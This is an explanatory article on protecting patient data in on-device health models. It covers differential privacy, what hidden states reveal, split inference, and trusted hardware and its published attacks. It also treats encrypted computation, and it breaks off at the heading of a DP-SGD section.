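# Keeping patient data private when models run on devices: differential privacy and what hidden states reveal

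## What a patient-data pipeline exposes and what differential privacy promises

On-device health models are machine-learning models that run on the watches, phones and bedside monitors that measure patients. A typical one takes in a heart trace or a stream of vital signs and returns an alarm, a risk score or a diagnosis. Running the model on the device keeps most of the raw data off the network, but many systems still send a server a result, a compact summary, or a half-finished calculation for a larger model to complete. Differential privacy is the main mathematical tool for limiting what such releases reveal. A computation with deliberate randomness is differentially private when changing one unit of data, such as one patient's record, hardly changes the probability of any result.

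Two groups of patients have privacy at stake. Training patients are those whose records were used to build the model. Inference patients are those whose data the model is processing now, since running a finished model is called inference. Protecting one group can leave the other unprotected.

### From the hospital database to the server log

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes how a clinical model is usually built and used. A hospital assembles records and removes names and other direct identifiers, trains the model, passes it to clinical sites and monitors it in use. During training, the hospital's staff and whoever runs its computers can see the records. After training, patient information can also leak to anyone who can query the model and, if the model is on a phone, to anyone who can copy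 it off the phone. Hospitals that prefer not to pool their records can use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends out only updates to the model's internal numbers. These updates also leak information about the training data. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) cites attacks that rebuilt training images and text from them.

At inference the data takes a different route. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) divides it into four layers. A sensor measures heart rate, for example, or an electrocardiogram (ECG, the electrical trace of the heartbeat). The edge device, a watch or phone, does as much processing as its chip allows. A nearby edge server, perhaps in the hospital, does the heavier processing, and the cloud hosts the wider application.

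Anyone who controls the device can see the raw signal. Sen and Dasgupta note that such devices often sit where strangers can handle them and run firmware that goes unpatched for long periods. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but an ordinary server decrypts the data before using it, so the server's operator can see whatever arrives. Privacy research therefore often assumes an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol and learns what it can from what it receives.

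A model's activations can remain in storage after it makes a prediction. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, lists activations that systems cache, log or index for search, any of which might later reach a database administrator, a contractor or an intruder. They are easy to leave out of the access rules for medical records because a row of several hundred decimals does not look like a medical record.

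### Hidden states

Most of those decimals are hidden states, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. In a phone app that examines a photograph of a mole, for example, the model's early layers turn the pixels into a few thousand numbers that represent edges, colour and texture. These numbers are the hidden state, and the later layers use them to compute a probability of melanoma.

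A model for data that arrives over time often keeps a recurrent state, a hidden state of fixed size that it updates at each step:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new measurement, h_{t-1} is the state after the previous one, and f is a function that the model learned in training and applies unchanged at every step. A bedside monitor might feed in heart rate and blood oxygen every minute and keep a state of 128 numbers, which is all that the model retains of the earlier readings. After three steps, the state is h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3), so the first reading can affect h_3 and every later state. Changing one measurement may therefore change hundreds of the values that the monitor sends out.

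An embedding is a hidden state that compactly summarizes a whole input. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied models that can turn a patient's history, given as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, into a single embedding. A hospital could store one embedding per patient and search them to find patients with similar histories.

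Split inference runs the first layers of a model on the device and the rest on a server. A watch might run three layers on thirty seconds of ECG and send the resulting hidden state to a server, which finishes the calculation and returns "atrial fibrillation", a common irregular heart rhythm. The server never receives the ECG itself, but how well this protects the patient's privacy depends on what someone can work out from the hidden state. Researchers have already reconstructed input text from language models' hidden states.

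### What an attacker may be after

An inversion attack tries to reconstruct the input. In the watch example, the server's operator would try to redraw the ECG from the hidden state.

Attribute inference seeks only one fact about the person, such as a diagnosis or an identity. The attacker collects hidden states from people whose status is already known, trains a small classifier (a probe) on them and applies it to the target. Tonekaboni and colleagues' tests include a probe for three groups of stigmatised conditions: infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health. A defence that prevents inversion may do little to stop attribute inference, because a hidden state can reveal whether the wearer has heart failure even when the attacker can't reconstruct the ECG from it. Some of this leakage is necessary for the product to work, since a server can't detect atrial fibrillation unless the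 state carries that information.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) summarises the standard method, which Shokri and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data they control and records how confident each model is about records inside and outside its training set. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two patterns apart and applies it to the real model. The risk grows with overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training records than on new ones.

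Showing that a patient's record was in a model's training data can itself disclose private information. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV or cancer, where membership reveals the diagnosis. The same review considers the threat overstated, because it holds that an inference endangers privacy only if it is unequivocal, and membership attacks very rarely are. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* gives the threat more weight, citing 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues in which the usual shadow-model attack substantially underestimated the true leakage. The two positions probably conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can be unreliable across thousands of patients and still be right about one with a very unusual record.

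### The definition, and how to read it

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, set out the form now in common use. Let M be a mechanism, meaning a computation with randomness in it. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

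Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy compares the results from any two datasets that differ in one record. For any set of possible results, the probability of getting a result in that set from the first dataset is at most e^ε times the probability from the second, plus δ. The rule holds with the datasets in either order, so neither can make a result much more likely than the other does.

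Epsilon (ε) sets the multiplier. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1.11, which means, according to a Columbia University lecture, that a person's privacy risk rises by no more than 11% when they let a company use their data. At ε = 1 the multiplier is 2.72. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain man's record is in a dataset. With ε = 1, and δ small enough to ignore, no output can justify raising that estimate above about 23%. Most of the medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed used an ε between about 5 and 10. At ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, and the same attacker's estimate could rise as high as 99.96%. That is the worst case, and a real attack may fall far short of it, but at ε = 10 the formula alone guarantees little privacy.

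Delta (δ) is roughly the probability that the ε bound fails. Karmitsa and colleagues show why it must be small with a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This mechanism satisfies the definition of differential privacy when δ exceeds 1/n, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. A common choice, 10⁻⁵, is small enough for a thousand patients but too large for a registry of a hundred thousand, where it equals 1/n.

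Differential privacy still allows people to learn general truths. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part, because the smoker's own record made no difference to the finding. Tonekaboni and colleagues make a similar distinction for clinical models. A model should suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not suspect it in one with hypertension and knee pain merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

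### How much noise a ward needs

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the mean heart rate on a ward of 25 patients. It first clips every reading to between 50 and 150 beats per minute, so that a reading of 190 counts as 150. Swapping one patient for another can now change the total by at most 100, and the mean by at most 100/25 = 4 beats per minute. This maximum change between neighbouring datasets is called the sensitivity. Without clipping, a single faulty reading could change the mean by any amount, so no finite amount of noise would be enough to hide it.

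(Neighbours here differ by replacing one patient, with the size of the ward public. Another convention adds or removes a record. Replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so Karmitsa and colleagues count the same ε as roughly twice as strong under it.)

The Gaussian mechanism publishes the true value plus noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When the output is a list of numbers, such as a hidden state, each number gets its own noise, and the sensitivity Δ is the greatest straight-line distance the whole list can move. The textbook formula is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.84 times the sensitivity.

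Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that this is more than necessary. Their analysis starts from the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier the published value is under one dataset than under its neighbour. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss itself follows a normal distribution. The textbook proof asks that it exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is sufficient but stricter than the definition requires. Balle and Wang derived the exact condition, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t:

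Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, **the smallest σ that satisfies the condition, found numerically, is about 3.73 times the sensitivity**. This is 23% less noise than the textbook formula gives. The privacy loss then averages only about 0.04, and ε = 1 is about 3.6 standard deviations above that average, so most releases reveal far less than the stated bound.

The textbook formula can also add too little noise, since its proof covers only ε below 1. At ε = 50 with the same δ, it adds less noise than the minimum that Balle and Wang prove necessary, so the privacy guarantee does not hold at that ε.

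For the ward, σ is 3.73 × 4, or about 15 beats per minute. If the true mean is 80, the published figure will fall between 65 and 95 about two times in three, which is useless to a clinician. Averages over larger groups need less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Across a hospital of 1,000 patients, the sensitivity drops to 0.1 and σ to 0.37 beats per minute, which nobody would notice.

### Repeated releases, and what counts as one change

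If the ward publishes its mean every hour for a day, the epsilons and deltas each add up under sequential composition, the basic rule for repeated releases, giving ε = 24 and δ = 0.00024. This running total is the privacy budget, and each further release adds to it.

For Gaussian noise, calculating ε for the whole day directly gives a much tighter bound than adding up the ε of each release. Treat the 24 means as one list. A patient who stays all day can change every mean by 4, so the list as a whole can move by 4 × √24, or about 19.6. Keeping the day's total ε at 1 then requires noise of 73 beats per minute on each mean. If the hospital keeps the original 15, Balle and Wang's condition gives an ε of about 6 for the whole day, which is far below 24 but still means a multiplier of about 400. If forty wards each publish a mean and no patient is on two wards, the overall ε is the largest of the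 forty, because releases about different people do not accumulate. This rule is called parallel composition.

So far, one change has meant swapping a whole patient, but the privacy unit could be smaller. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *event-level privacy* defines neighbours as databases that differ in one event, such as a single row. On the ward, an event is one patient's reading in one hour. Changing it moves only one of the 24 means, so noise of 15 gives ε = 1 for the entire day at event level, compared with about 6 at patient level for the same published numbers. Event-level privacy conceals whether a patient's heart raced at 3 p.m., but gives much weaker protection to a condition that shows in every reading. Karmitsa and colleagues describe a unit in between, the user-day, which covers everything one person contributes in a day.

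A general rule converts a privacy guarantee for one unit into a guarantee for a larger one. NIST loosely describes this rule as *group privacy*, where protection for one person implies weaker protection for a group, and how much weaker depends on the group's size. Karmitsa and colleagues give the exact version, in which protection for one record at (ε, δ) becomes protection for k records at (kε, k·e^{kε}·δ). With 24 readings at ε = 1, the new δ is far above 1, which guarantees nothing, so it is better to calculate the patient-level guarantee directly.

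An ε is almost meaningless without its unit, and buyers are in a poor position to ask for it. NIST warns that the technology lacks standards and that a vendor may promise that no one can be re-identified. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's official response.

Differential privacy still holds after post-processing. Once the hospital publishes the noisy mean, anyone can round it, plot it or feed it to another model without weakening the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original data. For example, if a mean below 50 is impossible, the hospital can raise a published mean of 30 to 50.

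### Who adds the noise

So far the hospital has held all the true readings and added noise to the result. This is central differential privacy, and it requires patients to trust the hospital. In local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its data before sending it. OpenDP's *The Local Model* points out that this protection holds even if someone intercepts the data or the user does not trust the collector.

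A survey method from 1965 is a simple example of differential privacy. Each person flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A person therefore says yes with probability 0.75 if their true answer is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single response proves what that person's true answer is, but with enough responses the surveyor can estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes.

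Local privacy requires a lot of noise because it must make any possible value hard to distinguish from any other. On the ward, the sensitivity of a single reading is therefore the full 100 beats per minute, and each watch must add noise of 373. Averaging over many patients reduces the noise, but slowly.

| Releases at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Noise in each mean, 25 patients | Noise in each mean, 1,000 patients |
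|---|---|---|
| One mean, central | 15 | 0.37 |
| 24 hourly means, central, event level | 15 | 0.37 |
| 24 hourly means, central, patient level | 73 | 1.8 |
| One mean, local | 75 | 12 |

(Standard deviations in beats per minute.)

It would take about 139,000 patients to bring the local version's noise down to one beat per minute. Few patients will know whether they have signed up to the central or the local form. According to *Models Matter*, existing explanations of differential privacy fail to set accurate expectations, because what people can expect depends on which form is used.

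### Training patients and inference patients

When a developer says that a health model "has differential privacy", the claim usually refers to training, most often with DP-SGD, a method that adds noise to each training step. In the formula, D and D′ are then two training sets that differ in one record. The inference patient is in neither set, because her ECG is an input to the finished model, and the definition places no limit on what happens to it. A model could satisfy the training guarantee even if its first layer sent an unaltered copy of her ECG to a server.

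People tend to misapply post-processing by extending the training patients' guarantee to the patient at inference. Mohammadi and colleagues are right that queries to a privately trained model count as post-processing and use no further privacy budget, but that budget covers only the patients in the training data. The inference patient's hidden state is computed from her raw data, to which nobody has added noise, so she has no differential privacy guarantee for post-processing to preserve.

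Bell tested this on GPT-2 Small, a small language model, after training it further with DP-SGD on 8,000 passages of Wikipedia text at ε of 2, 4 and 8. The attacker then received hidden states for 1,500 new passages and tried to match each one to its source. Every match was correct at all three settings. The task was relatively easy because the attacker only had to pick the right passage from a list of candidates, and the text was not medical. But the result follows from the definition of differential privacy, and there is no reason to expect an ECG model to be different. *Robust Privacy* (2026) argues for the same conclusion, that a defence that only constrains training cannot directly suppress what a model's outputs reveal about users' inputs.

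Protecting the inference patient requires adding noise to her own data before it leaves her device. That noise does nothing for the training patients, whose traces are in the model itself. She is also harder to protect than they are. The server must return a useful result about her alone, so the noise of 373 does not average out across many patients. *Inference Privacy* (Tian and Tandon, 2024) shows that parallel composition, which normally keeps the total ε from growing with each separate piece of data, doesn't help when all the pieces belong to one input. If her ECG is cut into ten segments and each is protected at ε = 1, the total ε is 10.

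Tian and Tandon propose a weaker guarantee that needs less noise. Local differential privacy makes any two inputs hard to tell apart, but their version does so only for inputs within a chosen distance of each other. For a distance of 5 beats per minute and ε = 1, noise from the Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than the Gaussian, needs a standard deviation of only about 7 beats per minute. The guarantee weakens as the inputs get farther apart. Each further 5 beats per minute adds 1 to ε, which reaches 20 across the whole range from 50 to 150. The noise therefore hides whether a patient's heart rate is 78 or 82, but hardly hides whether it is 60 or 150.

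## Choosing where the model runs and what leaves the device

One example is a watch that screens for atrial fibrillation. An optical sensor reads the pulse 50 times a second. A small recurrent model on the watch processes one second of readings at a time and updates a state of 64 numbers. Once a minute, a final layer turns the state into a probability of atrial fibrillation, and the watch alerts the wearer if the probability stays high. A paired phone shows the history, and the manufacturer's server runs a larger model that can tell several rhythm disorders apart.

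At two bytes per number, the raw signal takes up 100 bytes a second, or 8.6 megabytes a day. The state stays at 128 bytes however long the watch runs. That is too small to hold a day of heartbeats, but large enough to hold a diagnosis or the last second of the pulse signal.

| Data flow | What it contains | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Every pulse reading | The watch; the phone and the manufacturer's server if the watch uploads it |
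| Saved state | The 64 numbers, stored so that the model can resume after a restart | Anyone who can read the watch's storage; the server in split inference |
| Embedding | A summary of a night or a week | A hospital's or manufacturer's search index; researchers |
| Prediction | Probabilities and alerts | The wearer, the phone, a doctor, any app with permission |
| Crash log | An error report, sometimes with a copy of working memory | The manufacturer's engineers; an outside crash-reporting company |
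| Cloud backup | The phone's copy of the history, perhaps with saved states | The backup provider |
| Model update | Changes to the model after it trains on this wearer's data | The server that combines updates from many watches |

These flows overlap. A crash log or a backup may include the hidden state, so a promise that the state stays on the watch has to cover both. Even model updates can leak the data used to compute them.

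Personalising a cloud model requires more patient data to leave the device. Canali, Falcetta and colleagues (2025), in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and Personalization in Health Systems*, compare a standard and a personal model for a glucose monitor that sends its readings to the cloud for analysis. For the personal model, the wearer must first send a training set as well, such as a week of readings with the abnormal ones marked, which leaves the cloud holding a labelled medical record.

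### Keeping everything on the device

The monitor's own model easily fits on a watch. At this size, a gated recurrent unit, a common design, would have about 22,000 learned numbers and do about as many multiplications each second. At one byte each, the numbers take up about 22 kilobytes. Running the model on the watch requires no upload and loses no accuracy to noise or encryption, although a larger model on a server might be more accurate before any noise or encryption is applied.

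Local processing can also save power. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026), a review of models for wearables, notes that uploading raw signals adds delay and uses the radio, which drains the battery. It describes an atrial fibrillation screener that keeps its radio off until it has an alert to send. Bigger models run into the wearable's limits on memory, energy and heat. Running them on a phone instead helps, but software overheads there can delay the result by several seconds.

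If the watch transmits only when it detects atrial fibrillation, anyone who sees a transmission can infer the diagnosis, however strong the encryption. The watch could instead send a message of the same size every hour, whether or not anything has happened, but that would use some of the battery power that the alert-only design was meant to save.

Oloko-Oba and colleagues use the term "privacy-preserving inference" for the practical benefit of sending less raw data. That benefit is real, but it isn't a guarantee like differential privacy, and it applies mainly to the server. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's case for on-device processing is that users control their own devices, researchers can inspect them, and Apple keeps no privileged access. That leaves several other routes to the wearer's data:

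- **Theft and shared access.** Apple's file encryption stops even Apple from guessing an iPhone's passcode, which helps if a thief takes a locked phone. It does nothing against a partner who knows the passcode. The watch's storage needs encryption of its own, because the saved state is there.
- **Backups.** A backup copies the history to another company's servers. Unless only the wearer holds the key, that company can read it.
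- **Telemetry.** Usage statistics can be revealing without any heart data. A record that someone opened the help page on atrial fibrillation four times in a week is a strong hint.
- **Other apps.** Once the monitor writes a prediction to the phone's shared health records, any app with permission can read it and send it elsewhere.
- **The prediction itself.** "Possible atrial fibrillation" on a lock screen discloses the condition to whoever is nearby. Hiding the input doesn't help once the output is visible.

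### Split inference

If the manufacturer wants to use its larger model, the watch could run the recurrent part and send the state to the server. Sending the 128-byte state once a minute uses about a forty-seventh of the bandwidth of the raw signal, but sending it every second would use more than the raw signal. The saving therefore depends on how often the server needs an update.

The server's operator sees the state, the time it arrived and the account it came from. If the server also runs the final layer, the operator sees the diagnosis too. The designer can keep the diagnosis from the operator by running the final layers on the device.

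*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes such a system for text. A local computer converts each token (a word or part of one) into a hidden state, runs the first two of the model's 32 layers, and sends the result to a cloud server. The server runs the middle 28 layers and returns another hidden state. The local computer then runs the last two layers and picks the next token. Over a link with an 80-millisecond round trip, the system produced 8.7 to 9.3 tokens a second, with the same output as ordinary token-by-token generation. The local part needed 2 gigabytes of graphics memory for a model with 7 billion learned numbers, and 4.9 gigabytes for one with 12 billion.

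Each hidden state takes up about 8 kilobytes. A token of English text is about four characters long, so sending hidden states takes roughly 2,000 times as much data as sending the text. The server keeps a working memory of the conversation and deletes it after five minutes of inactivity.

Cunningham argues that reconstructing the text is computationally intractable without the model's embedding matrices, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Yet Cunningham's own inversion attack recovered about 59% of tokens when the first two layers were kept local, and about 35% when the first eight were. Privacy also depends on the server's operator not having the local layers. If the model is public, anyone can download them unless the user has privately retrained them. A mass-market heart monitor has the same weakness, because the manufacturer already has the local layers and every buyer gets a copy.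 Adding noise to the hidden state before sending it can strengthen the defence, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### A server with protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including its administrator. Before sending anything, the phone checks this environment through a process called attestation. The processor signs a statement of exactly which software it is running, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The phone verifies the signature and checks the software against an approved list. It then encrypts the request so that only the protected program can open it. The program decrypts the request, runs an ordinary model and encrypts the answer. The operator can see how much data arrives and when, but is not supposed to see the data itself.

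Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a large system of this kind. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and an anonymous token shows that the phone may use the service without revealing its owner. A front-end server passes the request only to model servers that have passed attestation. The front end and other software on general-purpose processors run in AMD's protected environment, SEV-SNP, while the models run on Google's own AI chips, on a platform that Google considers comparable.

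Google says the system discards user data at the end of the session, and that staff can't log in to the machines that process it, even in an emergency. By default, logs, monitoring data and memory dumps can't leave the system. When Google needs usage statistics, it receives only anonymous totals, such as differentially private ones. These rules deal with the crash-log problem on the server but not on the phone.

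Apple's system, Private Cloud Compute, originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that it would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with a protected environment called TDX, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple sets five requirements:

- The system keeps no user data after answering.
- Technical controls enforce its promises.
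- No administrator can gain special access while it runs.
- An attacker can't single out one user's requests.
- Outside researchers can check the software.

Apple publishes the programs themselves for inspection. In November 2025, Google published only their digital fingerprints, with wider inspection planned for later releases.

Protected hardware leaves accuracy unchanged because the model runs on decrypted data. The monitor would upload 6 kilobytes for a minute of pulse data, the same as with an ordinary server. Google says its serving system can handle millions of queries a second, far more than the encrypted methods described below can handle.

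Outside reviews can leave parts of a system unchecked. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025). They examined the overall design, the encrypted channels and the AI-chip platform, but the scope excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps. Several attacks have since targeted the AMD platform.

### How attackers have broken it

The wires between a processor and its encrypted memory modules are exposed to anyone who can open the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) tapped those wires with a device that a hobbyist could build for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value. The researchers worked out the processor's attestation key by matching repeated values while it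 signed a statement.

With that key, an attacker can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is protected. A phone that accepts any genuine Intel signature would encrypt the wearer's data for that machine, and the machine's owner could read all of it. The attacker therefore needs physical access to only one genuine processor, which doesn't have to be in the data centre the phone was supposed to use. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work with no protection, by presenting a statement from another computer. Intel told them that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will stop such physical attacks.

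One remedy is to accept only processors known to be in a secure building. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its system, which can be verified with a public key, and requires at least two independent sources of attestation for parts that could leak user data. If devices accept only hardware on the ledger, a key stolen from any other machine should be useless.

The approved machines can still be attacked. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that blocks selected writes to memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor doesn't detect the missing write. On Intel TDX, they used the board to switch a protected program into debug mode and to forge attestation. Installing it takes minutes, so a machine in an unlocked clinic cupboard is more exposed than one in a guarded data centre.

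Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports on Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. The attack lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory that SEV-SNP should protect, and it worked every time. *Mior* (2026) reached the same result in September by diverting the security processor's reads and writes during start-up so that memory protections never switched on. *SKYFALL* recovers data left in an AMD processor's cache. For Intel processors, *TDXRay* (2026) shows how a cloud operator can study a protected program through traces of its activity, such as its pattern of memory use. According to *TDXRay*, most deployments do not claim to stop such indirect leaks.

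The connection to a server can be insecure even when the chip's protections work. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker silently redirected a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

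These attacks don't breach Apple's or Google's whole service. Apple says it doesn't rely on protected hardware alone and also subjects the software underneath to outside inspection. But protected hardware is meant to keep out the operator, and most of these attacks start from an operator's level of access. The hardware protects well against a curious employee or careless logging, but its protection against a determined operator is much weaker than the marketing suggests.

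### Computing on data that the server can't read

Homomorphic encryption is one of two methods that let a server compute on data without decrypting it, so neither relies on the chip to protect the data. The device encrypts a reading x and keeps the key. The server runs the model f on the encrypted value and returns an encrypted result, which the device decrypts to get f(x) or a very close approximation.

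In secret sharing, the basis of much secure multiparty computation, the device splits each number into random-looking parts. Working modulo 1,000, it might split a heart rate of 72 into 641 and 431, which add up to 1,072, or 72 modulo 1,000. Each of two servers gets one part, which alone reveals nothing about the heart rate. The servers can recover it by pooling their parts, so privacy depends on them not colluding.

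The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. To multiply x by y, they need shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, prepared in advance. They reveal α = x − a and β = y − b, which look random because a and b are, and then compute

xy = c + αb + βa + αβ

Every multiplication therefore needs an exchange of messages, and a neural network does a great many of them.

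Trieu and colleagues timed models of different sizes on edge hardware using ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure. They then used the timings in a simulated network with 70 simultaneous users. The table excludes the time requests spent in the queue.

| Method | Time, AlexNet | Energy, AlexNet | Energy, LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 0.045 s | 0.0011 Wh | 0.0009 Wh |
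| Secret sharing, three parties | 21 s | 0.50 Wh | 0.016 Wh |
| Homomorphic encryption | 669 s | 20 Wh | 1.1 Wh |

(Per inference; secret sharing at 500 megabits a second.)

AlexNet, the larger model, is 95.8% accurate on these heartbeats, against 93.1% for LeNet-5. Choosing LeNet-5 cuts the energy for homomorphic encryption by a factor of 18. A single inference still takes about as much energy as a smartwatch battery holds, though servers can supply most of it. Secret sharing barely changes accuracy. Homomorphic encryption required rounding the models' numbers to a few bits, and at six bits accuracy was close to the original.

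Trieu and colleagues label the unencrypted row "differential privacy" because they trained that model with DP-SGD, which protects the patients in the training data but not the wearer.

Both encrypted methods still reveal the size and timing of messages, and neither limits what the final prediction discloses.

### Encrypted models with a memory

A recurrent model is particularly awkward to run under homomorphic encryption. Each multiplication adds error to an encrypted value, and practical schemes allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row before a slow refresh. If every step multiplies the previous state, 2,048 steps require about 2,000 multiplications in a row.

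Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, get around this with a state-space model, a type of recurrent model whose state follows a simple rule:

h_k = a_k h_{k-1} + s_k

Here a_k controls how much of the old state to keep, and s_k is what the new input adds. Two consecutive steps give h_2 = (a_2 a_1)h_0 + (a_2 s_1 + s_2), which has the same form as one step. The server can therefore merge neighbouring steps into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, without waiting for the earlier state. For 2,048 steps, this leaves only about 21 that must run one after another. The method wouldn't work on the heart monitor's gated recurrent unit, which passes the old state through nonlinear functions at every step, so the manufacturer would have to switch to a state-space model and train it.

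In FESC, the user's device holds the decryption key and the server holds the model. The server does the additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. For functions such as exponentials, the device and the server switch to secret shares and compute the result together. Only the device can decrypt the final answer. If both sides follow the protocol, the server's operator learns the length of the input and the size and timing of messages.

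Processing a document of 2,048 tokens on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, took 77.3 minutes and generated 73.8 gigabytes of traffic. With four processors it took 36 minutes. Processing 128 tokens took 4.4 minutes and generated 4.7 gigabytes, as much data as the heart monitor's raw signal produces in about a year and a half. However, the model has 84 million learned numbers, and a model the size of the heart monitor's would need far less time and traffic.

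Replacing the functions that are hard to compute under encryption with simpler approximations lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, and encryption changed it by no more than 0.15 points overall. Zhu and colleagues tested the encrypted version on a tenth of the documents, because running it on all of them would have taken an estimated 823 days of processor time. The documents were court opinions, scientific papers and patents, so it is still unclear how well the approximations suit medical signals.

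Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption*, used patient data, but for training. Their protocol lets several hospitals train one recurrent model without sharing their records, which each hospital processes locally with an encrypted copy of the model. The encrypted numbers can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the hospitals must refresh them together. The hospitals then add up their encrypted updates, and a researcher receives the total hidden by a random mask. No party can decrypt anything alone, and the design protects against collusion among all but one of the parties, as long as they follow the protocol.

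One training step took about a minute on desktop computers when two hospitals each processed 125 intensive-care stays of 48 hourly readings. At that speed, training on the 8,000 stays in the study's first dataset would take around 15 hours. Computing time grows roughly with the square of the state's size, so the heart monitor's state of 64 numbers would take about four times as long as the 31-number state used here.

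The task on that dataset was to predict death in hospital. The protocol's model scored an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.840 for an ordinary recurrent model trained on pooled data. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Models trained on half the data, as if each hospital had worked alone, scored 0.825 and 0.830.

Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement over the ordinary model to the simplified functions, which they say made the model less prone to overfitting. Encryption didn't cause the improvement, because they ran the accuracy tests on unencrypted data with the same functions, after checking that encryption noise barely changed the result. They also used the test patients to decide when to stop training, which probably inflated the measured accuracy of every model in the comparison. The study does show that hospitals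 can combine what they learn from their records without sharing the records, with little or no loss of accuracy. The finished model can still leak information about the patients it was trained on, since the protocol adds no differential privacy.

### Which placement suits which product

The watch is the obvious place to run the heart monitor's model. The model is small enough to run there, the wearer is the main person who needs the result, and an alert shouldn't depend on a phone signal. The manufacturer should focus on encrypting the saved state, keeping it out of crash logs and backups, and asking the wearer before sharing predictions.

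Protected hardware makes sense when a task needs a large model and an answer within seconds. For example, if the watch finds an irregular rhythm, the wearer could choose to send a few minutes of pulse data to the larger model. The manufacturer should then run that model in a data centre with strong physical security, not on a server in a clinic corridor, accept only listed machines and keep up with security updates.

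Encrypted computation suits cases where nobody at the server is allowed to see the data and the answer can wait, such as an overnight analysis by a small model. A watch lacks the bandwidth for the device's share of the work, so a phone or a hospital computer would have to do it. Encrypted computation suits joint training between hospitals even better, because hospitals have fast connections and no patient is waiting for the result.

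Split inference is the hardest to justify on privacy grounds alone. It is reasonable when the server's operator is already entitled to the readings and the aim is to save bandwidth or computing power. Otherwise the hidden state needs protection, either by adding noise to it or by running the server's half of the model on protected hardware. Someone who breaks that hardware's protection would get 64 numbers a minute, instead of the 3,000 pulse readings they would get if the device uploaded the raw signal.

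## Training the model on patient records with differential privacy

To build a watch that screens for atrial fibrillation, the manufacturer has to train its model on patients' pulse recordings in which doctors have already identified the heart rhythm. DP-SGD limits how much any one recording can affect the finished model, which protects these patients but not the people who later wear the watch.

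### One step of DP-SGD

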